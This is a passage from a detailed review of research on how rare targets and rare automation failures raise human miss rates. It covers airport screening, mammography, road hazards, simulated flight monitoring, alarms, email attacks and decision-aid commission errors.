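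A separate experiment let people confirm or change each answer before continuing. They still missed 34% of hazards at 4% prevalence and 18% at 50%, so accidental responses can't have been the main cause.

In the last experiment, 32 new participants missed 36.6% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%. Half of them had read a warning that people often miss rare events, but the warning made no significant difference. These figures are rough, because each person saw only five hazards in the 1% condition. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, participants missed fewer of the hazards with high danger ratings, but they missed even these more often when hazards were rare.

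### Targets rarer than one in a thousand

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied item frequencies too low to test practically in a laboratory. They used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for prohibited items in simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. Of the game's 78 kinds of prohibited item, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found only 27% of these, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, in data from about 200 million trials.

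Detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency (adjusted *R*² of 0.92), so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. If players miss 8% of an item that appears in 1% of bags, they let it through in eight bags in 10,000, and if they miss 73% of an item that appears in 0.1% of bags, they let it through in about seven. Making an item ten times rarer therefore hardly reduces the joint rate, the share of bags in which the item is present and missed, if the two group averages are typical.

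The researchers analysed an existing game, so they did not assign items to frequencies at random. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognize, and players risked nothing by missing them. We can therefore be more confident in the direction of the gap than in its size.

Prohibited items as a whole were not ultra-rare in the game, so players had good reason to keep searching. Mitroff's explanation is that they gave low priority to the items they almost never saw. Mammography is similar in that cancer is present in about 0.5% of cases, but one of its signs, a distortion in the pattern of the breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05%. Users of an aid that fails in 5% of cases could likewise watch for failures and still miss most instances of one unusual kind.

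### Screeners and radiologists

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. The evidence suggests that experts are also subject to the low-prevalence effect, despite their years of practice and their knowledge of how serious a miss can be. Wolfe reports similar effects in newly trained airport screeners and in cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer. Peltier and Becker cite a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but without a matching figure at high prevalence, nobody can tell how much of that is due to the rarity of targets.

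The most direct evidence comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without cancer to a hospital's routine work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each added mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, who together missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers. The false-positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not significant.

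The clinic missed 15 cancers. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. All 15 were therefore detectable, though some were hard to find.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues plausibly argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, but an announced test can make people look harder, and a reader in a laboratory can flag a doubtful mammogram without putting a healthy woman through more tests. The clinic figure is also based on only 50 readings, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%.

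A cleaner comparison would be very hard to arrange, because radiologists would know at once that something was wrong if half of a clinic's mammograms suddenly showed cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal cases. Wolfe suggests that rarity might account for perhaps half of the errors in screening. That estimate is probably nearer to an upper limit, because it depends on attributing most of the gap between clinic and laboratory to prevalence.

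### How accuracy can stay constant while misses rise

A 2003 laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues seems to contradict these results. They found that prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy, and Fleck and Mitroff cited this finding to support their own argument. The disagreement depends largely on what "accuracy" means.

Gur's group used the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots a reader's hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every criterion the reader could adopt. The area equals the probability that the reader will find a randomly chosen diseased case more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance performance and 1 is perfect. A reader who becomes stricter moves along the same curve, so the area stays the same. The two people in the earlier example who shared a *d′* of 2, but missed 16% and 50%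 of failures, would both have an area of about 0.92.

Suppose a radiologist scores how suspicious each case looks from 0 to 100 and recalls every patient who scores above 50. If the rarity of disease leads the radiologist to score every case 15 points lower, the cases stay in the same order and the area under the ROC curve doesn't change. But a patient with cancer who would have scored 60 now scores 45 and isn't recalled.

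Evans and colleagues report that when Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in criterion. A reader who gives up before reaching a tumour will rate the case much like a healthy one, so the ratings separate the two kinds of case less well and the area under the ROC curve falls. Because the area stayed constant, rarity probably did not make radiologists end their searches much sooner, at least in that laboratory.

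*d′* can also mislead because its usual formula assumes that cases with targets vary as much as cases without them. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, note that recent studies of prevalence favour an alternative called *d*ₐ, with a slope of 0.6, which allows cases with targets to vary more. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Calculated from the average rates in the first road-hazard experiment, *d′* rises slightly as hazards become rare, from 2.26 to 2.42, but *d*ₐ falls from 2.08 to 1.88. A slope that suits baggage may not suit traffic, but what looks like only a change of criterion could include a small loss of sensitivity.

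### How feedback can remove or reverse the effect

In 2018 David Levari and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. People judged whether dots ranging from blue to purple were blue. When the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, people called more of the in-between dots blue. Levari's group named this prevalence-induced concept change and also found it when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical.

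In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced the difference to feedback. They analysed the judgements of 51 people who saw the share of blue dots drop from 50% to 10%. People became less willing to call a dot blue if the computer told them after each dot whether they were right, and more willing if it didn't. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only how often they are saying "no" and try to even things out, while people with feedback find that more and more of their mistakes are false alarms and so become stricter.

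In visual search without feedback, making targets rare seems neither to raise nor to lower the miss rate. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), 106 people searched for a letter T among Ls with feedback and missed more targets at 20% prevalence than at 80%. Among another 98 people who did the same task without feedback, prevalence had no reliable effect on misses, but false alarms were more frequent when targets were rare. In the road-hazard task without feedback, Kosovicheva and colleagues found miss rates of 26.6% at 4% prevalence and 23.6% at 50%, which did not differ significantly. When participants received feedback only on their misses, the rates were 25.6% at 4% prevalence and 16.1% at 50%.

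Feedback can't be essential, though, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and the miss rate still tripled in the group that couldn't correct its answers. They did tell participants before every set of 200 displays whether tools would be common or rare, but this is only part of the explanation, since drivers in the road-hazard task were also told that hazards would be rare. The clarity of the targets may matter too. A tool is hard to mistake once seen, so people could learn for themselves how rare tools were, whereas drivers who only glimpsed a hazard would be unsure whether they had seen one.

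Professionals get partial feedback at best. Further tests will usually show that a recalled patient is healthy, but a radiologist may never learn about a cancer they missed. Feedback that consists mostly of false alarms should make people less willing to report a target. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest something similar for drivers, who find out whenever they brake unnecessarily.

Misleading feedback can change people's error rates by changing how often they expect targets, even when the actual frequency stays the same. In an experiment that Peltier and Becker describe, researchers told one group that they had missed a target on 20% of the displays they had correctly called empty. This group then found more targets but also raised more false alarms.

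Practice has a less predictable effect. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only one improved detection. It placed a burst of frequent targets with feedback among rare targets without feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In the road-hazard task, each session began with 40 practice clips, half of which contained hazards, but participants still showed a strong low-prevalence effect. Feedback continued after practice in most of those experiments, so participants could soon learn that hazards had become rare. The earlier concern about practice blocks full of aid failures therefore applies most to experiments that withhold feedback after practice.

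### When the rare event is an aid failure

| Search task | Source | Missed when targets were more common | Missed when targets were rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools in simulated luggage | Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 7% (at 50% prevalence) | 30% (at 1%) |
| Tools among photographs, no corrections | Fleck and Mitroff | 10% (at 50%) | 31% (at 2%) |
| Road hazards | Kosovicheva and colleagues | 18% (at 50%) | 40% (at 4%) |
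| Road hazards | Kosovicheva and colleagues | 37% (at 10%) | 57% (at 1%) |
| Cancers in mammograms | Evans and colleagues | 12% (at 50%) | 30% (at about 1%) |

Most of these comparisons start from 50% prevalence, but aids in experiments more often fail in about 10% of cases. Lowering prevalence from 10% to 1% multiplied the miss rate by about 1.9 in the 2005 tool search and 1.6 in the road-hazard task. Many real aids fail in less than 1% of cases, and the main evidence for that range comes from a phone game.

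The analogy is closest for omission errors. When an aid gives no alert, the user is searching for targets the aid has missed, which are very rare if the aid is good. In the earlier example of an aid that screens 1,000 cases, target prevalence was 1% overall but only about 0.1% among cases without an alert. The mammograms that Evans and colleagues used carried marks from detection software, so their radiologists may have been searching for some cancers that the software had missed. However, the 30% miss rate combines any such cancers with those the software marked.

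Commission errors have no close counterpart in these experiments. An alert shows the user where to look, so giving up the search early matters less, and the main question is how much evidence the user needs to dismiss the alert. False alerts may not be rare either, since most alerts in the same example were false.

A searcher also knows roughly what a tool looks like and can see the whole image. An aid failure is often not visible, because a screen without an alert looks the same whether the aid is right or wrong, and the evidence of the failure may be somewhere else. Visual search therefore leaves out much of the effort of checking an aid. If that effort leads people to skip more checks as failures become rarer, the conditional error rate could rise more steeply with a real aid than in a search task.

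The effect of rare failures is harder to predict when users seldom learn whether the aid was right. Concept change would lead them to question more borderline answers as clear failures disappeared, while the low-prevalence effect would lead them to accept more of them. Users who firmly believe that an aid is reliable seem more likely to accept borderline answers, but none of these search experiments tested the effect of that belief.

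Tests with common targets can still help identify good searchers. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students the same search at 50% and 10% prevalence, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.67, which accounts for about 45% of the variation in performance with rarer targets. The students who did best at 10% prevalence also tended to search longer before answering that there was no target. An employer could use a short test with frequent failures to choose reviewers for an aid, as long as it did not treat the scores as estimates of how many rare failures those reviewers would catch.

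## Monitoring experiments that vary how often automation fails

Supervising an aid differs from searching an X-ray because the aid finds most of the problems and the person usually has other work to do at the same time. The most quoted error rates for this kind of supervision come from the simulated flights in Linda Skitka's first study, published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. The aid in that study failed equally often for everyone who used it. Other researchers have varied how often the automation fails, or how often the system it controls breaks down, and compared how much people miss.

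### Error rates in the simulated flights

The aid in those flights failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while students without an aid missed 0.18 (3%). The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65%). Skitka concludes that having an aid causes the omission errors, since both groups faced the same events on the same screen.

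However, unaided students had to notice an event about every 40 seconds, which gave them good reason to keep looking at the gauges, while aided students had to notice one without help only about every eleven minutes. The low-prevalence effect alone could account for some of the gap. This may not matter much in practice, because any good aid makes unannounced events rare. The 3% also reflects lenient scoring, since any response to one of the six events, even a wrong one, counted as noticing it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, only correct responses counted, and unaided students scored 82% compared with 94% for aided students.

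The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in its directives. Students estimated these figures at about 81% and 82%, so they thought it failed roughly three times as often as it did. This is surprising because they noticed only about three or four of the six events it failed to announce. Perhaps the failures they noticed were memorable, or perhaps the warning that the aid was imperfect led them to guess low.

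Whatever the reason, the students expected more failures than the programmed 6%, yet they still missed two in five. Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid gave wrong directives made fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 for omissions and −0.44 for commissions. (One sentence in the report states the opposite, but it contradicts the report's own table.) These correlations don't show that expecting failures makes people catch them, because someone who catches more failures will also remember more of them and so give a higher estimate afterwards.

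Skitka's second study used the same number of failures, six of each kind, in four flights instead of eight. If the flights were equally long, failures came twice as often. The omission rate was lower, at 31%, which fits the idea that people catch more failures when failures are frequent. The commission rate barely changed among students who had the ordinary training, who followed 3.84 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.92 in the first study. The second study also had shorter sessions, and half of its crews had two members, although the second member made no significant difference. Comparing the two studies is therefore a poor substitute for changing the failure rate within one experiment.

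### Changing the number of failures in ten minutes

Many researchers have used a computer task that simulates parts of flying. The participant keeps a drifting target centred with a joystick, pumps fuel between tanks and watches four gauges for malfunctions. Automation can take over watching the gauges, leaving the participant to catch any malfunctions it misses. Researchers use this setup to study complacency, in which people monitor automation too little and so miss its failures.

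Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave the task to 24 adults in four half-hour sessions. The gauges showed 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. The automation always missed two of these for some participants and seven for others, and for another group it switched between two and seven every ten minutes. Continuous monitoring has no separate cases, so failure prevalence here is the share of malfunctions that the automation missed, which was 12.5% or 44%. These rates equal 12 and 42 failures an hour.

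The groups with constant failure rates did not differ significantly from each other, even though one encountered three and a half times as many failures, a result the experimenters found somewhat surprising. Participants whose automation alternated between failure rates were catching more than 80% of failures after the first 40 minutes, while detection stayed low in the constant groups. The experimenters suggested that unchanging automation encourages people to form an early, fixed opinion of how good it is.

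The lack of a difference between two and seven failures is weak evidence that frequency doesn't matter, because the 24 participants were spread over four arrangements, with about six in each. The experimenters had also told everyone to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, though they added that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision, so people may have missed some failures because they were following the first instruction. Both failure rates were also very high, and an aid that misses one malfunction in eight gives its users plenty of reasons to doubt it.

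A later experiment found a more regular pattern. In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey assigned 65 engineering students to one of four alarm systems or to no alarm. The gauges again showed 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, for half an hour. The alarms missed five, four, two or one of every 16 malfunctions, and the students caught 75%, 71%, 58% and 51%, respectively, of the malfunctions their alarm missed.

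The differences were not statistically significant. Each alarm had only 13 users, and users of the best one faced three failures each, so the 51% is 20 catches out of 39. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 68%, even if every response is independent. One inattentive student can account for several misses, so counting all responses as independent would misleadingly make the gap between the best and worst alarms appear statistically significant.

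If the averages are right, students' adaptation to the more reliable alarm took away part of its benefit. With the alarm that missed five malfunctions in 16, about 7.9% of all malfunctions went undetected by both the alarm and the student. With the alarm that missed one in 16, 3.0% did. The second alarm failed a fifth as often, but the share of malfunctions that went undetected fell only to about two fifths. If students had still caught 75% of the malfunctions the alarm missed, that share would have fallen to 1.6%.

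Eye tracking suggests that students changed how much they checked. Users of the worst alarm spent as much of their time looking at the gauges as students with no alarm, and both groups looked more as the session went on. Users of the two best alarms looked less, and their share of time on the gauges hardly changed. This comparison probably understates the difference in unprompted checking, because whenever an alarm went off, students had to look at the gauges to find out which one had the problem. The best alarm prompted 15 such looks every ten minutes and the worst prompted 11.

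The extra checking took effort. Students with the worst alarm began with the most accurate joystick tracking of any group but had lost that lead by the last ten minutes. They did compensate for their alarm, though. In those ten minutes, the four groups no longer differed significantly in the share of malfunctions caught by either the student or the alarm.

Onnasch and colleagues also suggest why some experiments find no effect of failure frequency. People may decide either to rely on an aid or to watch for themselves, rather than adjust their reliance gradually. Two failure rates would then produce different behaviour only if they lie on opposite sides of the rate at which people switch. That switching point would resemble the break-even point for checking, and it could explain why seven failures made no more difference than two in the 1992 experiment. But with about six people in each group,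 chance explains that result just as well.

Two further sets of experiments had results consistent with the alarm study. May and colleagues varied the automation's reliability in 1993. According to Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when reliability was lower, but even with unreliable automation they detected fewer than when they did the whole task manually.

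*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) reports two experiments that became the basis of Bailey and Scerbo (2007). Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching its displays for failures, and the second experiment tested whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. With highly reliable systems, detection kept getting worse as participants gained experience. Participants placed more trust in more reliable systems, and those with higher trust monitored less well.

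The continuing decline matters because most laboratory experiments last only one session. If people are still adapting in a third session, single-session experiments will overestimate how many failures long-term users catch. Some of the decline could be boredom, which also builds up with experience. The difficulty of the monitoring was among the strongest influences on performance, so an experiment with easy gauges may find less adaptation than one with displays that are hard to interpret.

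### When monitoring is the only task

The effect of reliability seems to depend on whether people have something else to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the 1992 findings together with a second experiment, with 40 participants in total. In the second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they detected failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable the automation was or whether its reliability changed.

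This fits the theory of checking, since a person with a joystick task loses a moment of tracking by looking at the gauges, while a person without one loses almost nothing. The students with the hidden mining carts could also check without losing much.

The effort of checking automation is mostly attention rather than eye movement. Merritt and colleagues describe two attempts to prevent complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen. Neither worked, even though the centre is about the easiest place to look. Where people look still matters, however. In a 2005 air traffic control study by Metzger and Parasuraman, people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process.

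Removing the other tasks to get cleaner data may therefore also remove the effect of failure prevalence. A low error rate from such an experiment should apply to someone whose only duty is to watch one aid, but not to a pilot, a nurse or anyone else who supervises automation between other tasks. Even for someone who only watches the aid, a half-hour laboratory session may be too short to lose interest.

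### One failure in a session

In 1996 Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman had the automation fail only once per session, to try to match real conditions more closely. According to Onnasch and colleagues, the pair found that people monitored less efficiently when the system was highly reliable.

When the automation fails only once, each participant has only one chance to be right or wrong, so each group's percentage can change only in large steps, and only a large difference between groups will be statistically significant.

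Manual practice can also distort the result of such a test. During practice, participants have to respond to every malfunction, so they get used to acting often. In the test, the automation handles nearly everything. A participant who misses the one failure may have missed it because of the automation, or because the test required action much less often than practice did.

In the 1960s Colquhoun and Baddeley tested the effect of such a mismatch by training observers with either frequent or rare signals before testing them. Performance declined more steeply during the test among observers trained with frequent signals. Part of the decline that vigilance researchers usually attributed to tiredness or boredom therefore came from observers correcting an expectation they had formed in training.

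Carry-over from training can bias a measured error rate in either direction. People who have practised with frequent failures still expect them early in a test, so they will catch more than experienced users would. But if the experimenter wants to study a real drop in checking, frequent failures in practice will make that drop look steeper, because people start from an unusually high level of checking. Practising at the test's low failure rate removes the mismatch but gives people little experience of what a failure looks like. An experimenter could teach people to recognize failures in a separate, clearly labelled demonstration, and then run an ordinary practice block at the test rate.

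### Rare spacecraft faults and rare email attacks

Some experiments vary how often the monitored system goes wrong while keeping any automation perfectly reliable. They change target prevalence rather than how often the automation fails, though reviews sometimes cite them alongside experiments that vary automation failures.

Marquez and Ramirez, in *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, had ten pilots fly Moon landings in a large motion simulator at NASA. Each pilot made 32 test landings, half of them on autopilot. A thruster or the radar failed in 75% of landings for five pilots and in 25% for the other five. Pilots had to detect each fault and identify its type. The group with frequent faults did so for 92.5% of them. The other group did so for 87.5% according to the paper's text, or about 80% according to its table.

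The difference was in sensitivity (*d′*), which was significantly lower in the 25% group, and not in the criterion. In the visual-search experiments, mainly the criterion changed. With five pilots in each group and a *p*-value of 0.048, the sensitivity result could easily be due to chance. The training may explain why the criterion did not shift. All ten pilots had 34 to 46 training landings, and once faults were introduced, they occurred in half of the landings. This was meant to avoid creating an expectation of any particular frequency, but it probably created an expectation of about 50%. Both groups may have carried that expectation into the test, which was shorter than the training.

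Marquez and Ramirez recommend assessing pilots at both high and low fault frequencies, but suggest using a single high frequency to study other influences on detection. That is reasonable for choosing between two cockpit displays if the same display is better whether faults are common or rare. If a display helps only people who are already checking often, an experiment with frequent faults will overstate its benefit.

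*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested much lower frequencies in simulated office work. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of attack frequency, as it did for rare items in the airport-screening game. The sample was small, at 33 students according to the security company Kaspersky. If they were divided evenly among the three rates, eleven people received three attacks each at the 1% rate, so that result rests on about 33 attacks.

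In filtered email, target prevalence and failure prevalence nearly coincide. Someone whose employer filters incoming mail sees only the attacks the filter missed, so a better filter makes attacks in the inbox rarer. Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox", in which better automation leaves people worse at catching what remains. The paradox concerns the conditional error rate, which is the share of attacks reaching the inbox that people miss. If a filter cuts attacks from 20% of messages to 1%, the number that succeed will still fall unless people become at least twenty times as likely to miss each one, which is impossible if they were already missing more than 5%.

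### Comparing the miss rates

| Experiment | What people had to catch | How often it happened | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onnasch and colleagues | Malfunction without an alarm | 31% of malfunctions (30 an hour) | 25% |
| Onnasch and colleagues | Malfunction without an alarm | 25% of malfunctions (24 an hour) | 29% |
| Onnasch and colleagues | Malfunction without an alarm | 12.5% of malfunctions (12 an hour) | 42% |
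| Onnasch and colleagues | Malfunction without an alarm | 6% of malfunctions (6 an hour) | 49% |
| Skitka, first study | Event without a prompt | 6% of events (about 5 an hour) | 41% |

| Marquez and Ramirez | Spacecraft fault | 75% of landings | 8% |
| Marquez and Ramirez | Spacecraft fault | 25% of landings | 13% to 20% |

Within each experiment that varied frequency, people missed a larger share of failures or faults when they were rarer. Frequency predicts the miss rate less well across experiments. Skitka's students missed 41% of unannounced events, which came about five times an hour. The miss rate was 49% for the best alarm, which failed about as often, and 42% for an alarm that failed 12 times an hour. No aid in the table failed nearly as rarely as once in 1,000 malfunctions.

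Experiments that vary reliability also vary how many failures each person encounters. In the alarm study, users of the least reliable alarm encountered 15 failures in half an hour and users of the most reliable one encountered three, so the first group had five times as much practice in spotting an unannounced malfunction. The first failure was also a third of the total for the most reliable alarm, but only a fifteenth for the least reliable. If people are especially likely to miss a first failure, users of the most reliable alarm will miss a larger share of failures on average, even if nobody adjusts to the failure rate.

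Giving both groups 15 failures would not solve the problem. The number of failures is the malfunction rate times the session length times the share of malfunctions the automation misses, so the groups would also have to differ in session length or malfunction rate. At the original pace, users of the best alarm would need two and a half hours to encounter 15 failures, and by then they would be more tired and have seen the alarm succeed many more times. Fitting 15 failures into half an hour would require 240 malfunctions, one every seven and a half seconds, which would make it a different task. In Sawyer's *Cyber Vigilance*, people monitoring a computer network performed worse when events came faster and when attacks made up a smaller share of them.

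A better approach is to vary what people experience first and then give everyone the same test. The 1992 experiment came close to this in its last 20 minutes, when the automation stopped working and every participant had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block. Detection improved in the groups whose automation had been constantly reliable or unreliable, but it did not reach the level of the groups whose automation had alternated between the two. Everyone had the same task, so the remaining difference must have come from their earlier experience or from differences between the participants. The experiment shows an effect of variability, though, rather than of average failure rate.

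Parasuraman's participants caught more failures when the automation's reliability alternated than when it stayed constant, possibly because the changes kept them alert. Testing one group of people at several failure rates in turn is efficient, but it may raise detection in the same way. Most real aids perform at much the same level from one day to the next, so the constant condition is closer to ordinary use.

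### Unannounced losses of reliability

Sometimes an aid gets worse without anyone announcing it, for example when a camera lens becomes dirty or a factory changes its materials. Its users then still expect the old failure rate. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, examined how large a loss of reliability has to be before people report it.

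A reanalysis used data from an experiment in which 60 people checked an aid that inspected smartphone screens for scratches. In each of 12 scenarios, participants first completed at least 60 training trials with an aid that was 75% or 90% reliable. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked each answer and pressed a button if they judged that the aid had become worse. The table gives the probability, calculated from the fitted model, that a typical participant would have pressed the button by the end.

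| Loss of reliability | Aid began at 75% | Aid began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

By the end of the 100 trials, participants had a 50% chance of reporting a loss of 2.5 points in reliability when the aid began at 75%, and a loss of 4.6 points when it began at 90%. Tan and colleagues think that a good early record makes people treat the first extra errors as bad luck. The higher threshold looks like the result of a stricter criterion for reporting rather than poorer perception. Participants who began with the better aid also raised far fewer false alarms, and their reports increased more steeply with the size of the loss. They had a clearer signal, because a five-point loss means 50% more failures for an aid that began at 90% reliability, but only 20% more for one that began at 75%.

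Time had a large effect. After only 20 trials, the estimated loss needed for an even chance of a report was 16 to 18 points. This is an extrapolation, because the largest loss in the experiment was 10 points.

Nearly half of these participants would have missed a five-point loss in the better aid, even though they knew the aid might deteriorate, were looking for it and checked every answer. Users of a very reliable aid have much less evidence of a change. If reliability drops from 99.9% to 99.8%, the aid fails twice as often, but about 82% of users will see no failure in their next 100 cases, compared with 90% before the change. Most users would have no reason to check more, and the joint error rate would double.

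## First failures compared with later failures

Each failure that people notice changes what they expect from an aid, so an experiment with ten seeded failures measures responses to ten different situations. Before the first failure, a participant has only seen the aid succeed. If the aid fails in 10% of cases, the participant reaches the tenth failure after about 100 cases, having already seen nine. Someone whose aid fails once in 1,000 cases would need about 9,000 cases to see nine failures. The first failure therefore better represents a rare failure in the field, because both follow a run of correct answers.

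A first failure in the laboratory is still an imperfect model of one in real use. It usually follows a few dozen successes, while a real one may follow thousands. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, argues that people respond worst to a first failure because they don't expect it at all. They may not notice that anything is wrong, may not understand what the automation was doing, or may have lost the skill to do the job by hand. A laboratory session can easily produce unnoticed failures, but it is too short for people to lose their manual skills.

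Experiments usually introduce one failure after a run of correct performance. In an air traffic control simulation that Wickens describes, 48 people with experience of the job worked several blocks with an aid that resolved every conflict between aircraft correctly. The aid then recommended a manoeuvre into the path of another aircraft. The half of the participants who had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes coped much better with this first failure. The error rate at a first failure therefore depends on how easily people can check the advice, as well as on how much the failure surprises them.

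Each participant can experience only one first failure. Giving them a different aid afterwards would not reset their expectations, because they would already know that aids in this laboratory can fail. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) note in *Predicting the unpredictable* that studies of unexpected events in flight simulators often get a single data point per pilot. If the true error rate is 20%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 62 people. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30% requires roughly 290 people in each group.

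### An early failure in a simulated spacecraft

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) separated the effect of an earlier failure from the effect of a run of successes. In the experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in which valves could stick and sensors could break. When a fault occurred, an alarm came on and an aid offered a diagnosis. If the student confirmed it, the aid carried out the repair. To check the diagnosis first, the student had to click on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so checking took time away from these tasks.

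The students spent about four hours on the first day learning to diagnose faults without the aid, and they had to pass a 45-minute test on the second. On the third day, the experimenters introduced the aid, said that its reliability was high but not perfect, and warned the students to cross-check every diagnosis before confirming it.

For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. All students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a critical wrong one, which ended the session. The experimenters had told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so that nobody could anticipate the end. Each of the four groups had 22 students.

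| Earlier wrong diagnosis | Correct diagnoses before the critical failure | Students who followed the critical wrong diagnosis | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 13% to 48% |
| No | 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 5% to 33% |
| Yes | 5 | 0 of 22 (0%) | 0% to 15% |
| Yes | 20 | 2 of 22 (9%) | 3% to 28% |

Overall, 9 of the 44 students without an earlier failure made the commission error (about 20%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one (4.5%). Wilson's method gives intervals of about 11% to 35% for the first group and 1% to 15% for the second. The intervals in the table use this method, which suits small samples better than the usual "plus or minus" formula. For 2 of 44, that formula gives an impossible lower limit of −1.6%.

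Reichenbach and colleagues report a significant difference (*p* < 0.03). Fisher's exact test, which is safer with only 11 errors in total, gives *p* = 0.049. The error rate at the first failure was four and a half times the later rate, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from just over 1 to about 20. Experiencing an earlier failure probably reduces errors, but 88 students are too few to show by how much.

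If the same two rates applied more generally, the average error rate in an experiment with ten failures per person would be about 6%, less than a third of the rate at the first failure. Many experiments mix first and later failures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one in which each radiologist saw ten correct AI suggestions and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong, so only one of the 12 was a first failure.

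The number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect. Among students without an earlier failure, the error rate was lower after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, but with 22 students in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 36 percentage points to a rise of 11.

Twenty successes are also a short run. For the delta-rule learner in the earlier example, the expected failure rate falls from 22% to 19% after five successes and 12% after 20. Both rates are well above the level at which most people would think checking is pointless. So the experiment suggests that one failure can matter more than 15 extra successes, but it can't show what a thousand extra successes would do.

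Two features of the design may have made the early failure unusually instructive. It always came at the first fault, before students had settled into a routine, and a failure halfway through might have changed their habits less. Unlike many users at work, students also found out quickly if they had accepted a wrong diagnosis, because the repair failed, the alarm stayed red and they had to keep controlling the system by hand.

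### Checking without taking in the answer

After the critical failure, the program stopped and the experimenters asked students what they had checked and what it had shown. Combined with the record of mouse clicks, the answers revealed three routes to a commission error:

- Six of the 11 students who erred had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened every necessary reading but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low.
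- One had opened the readings and understood that they contradicted the aid, but followed its advice anyway and could give no clear reason.

Psychologists compare the second route to "looking but not seeing", in which people look at something without paying attention to it. Poor memory is an unlikely explanation, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall everything they had checked.

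An earlier experiment with the same simulation also points to inattention. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes it alongside a fuller account of the 88-student experiment. Forty-two students used one of three versions of the aid, which gave 18 correct diagnoses before its first wrong one. Eighteen students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of these had opened every reading needed to reject it. Of 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard to diagnose.

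Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues think the students who missed it still clicked through the checks they had learned in training but stopped paying attention to the results.

If an aid's successes turn checking into a routine, people can become less likely to detect a failure when they check, even though they check almost as often. A hospital or factory that counts clicks to see whether its staff are checking the aid would then miss the problem.

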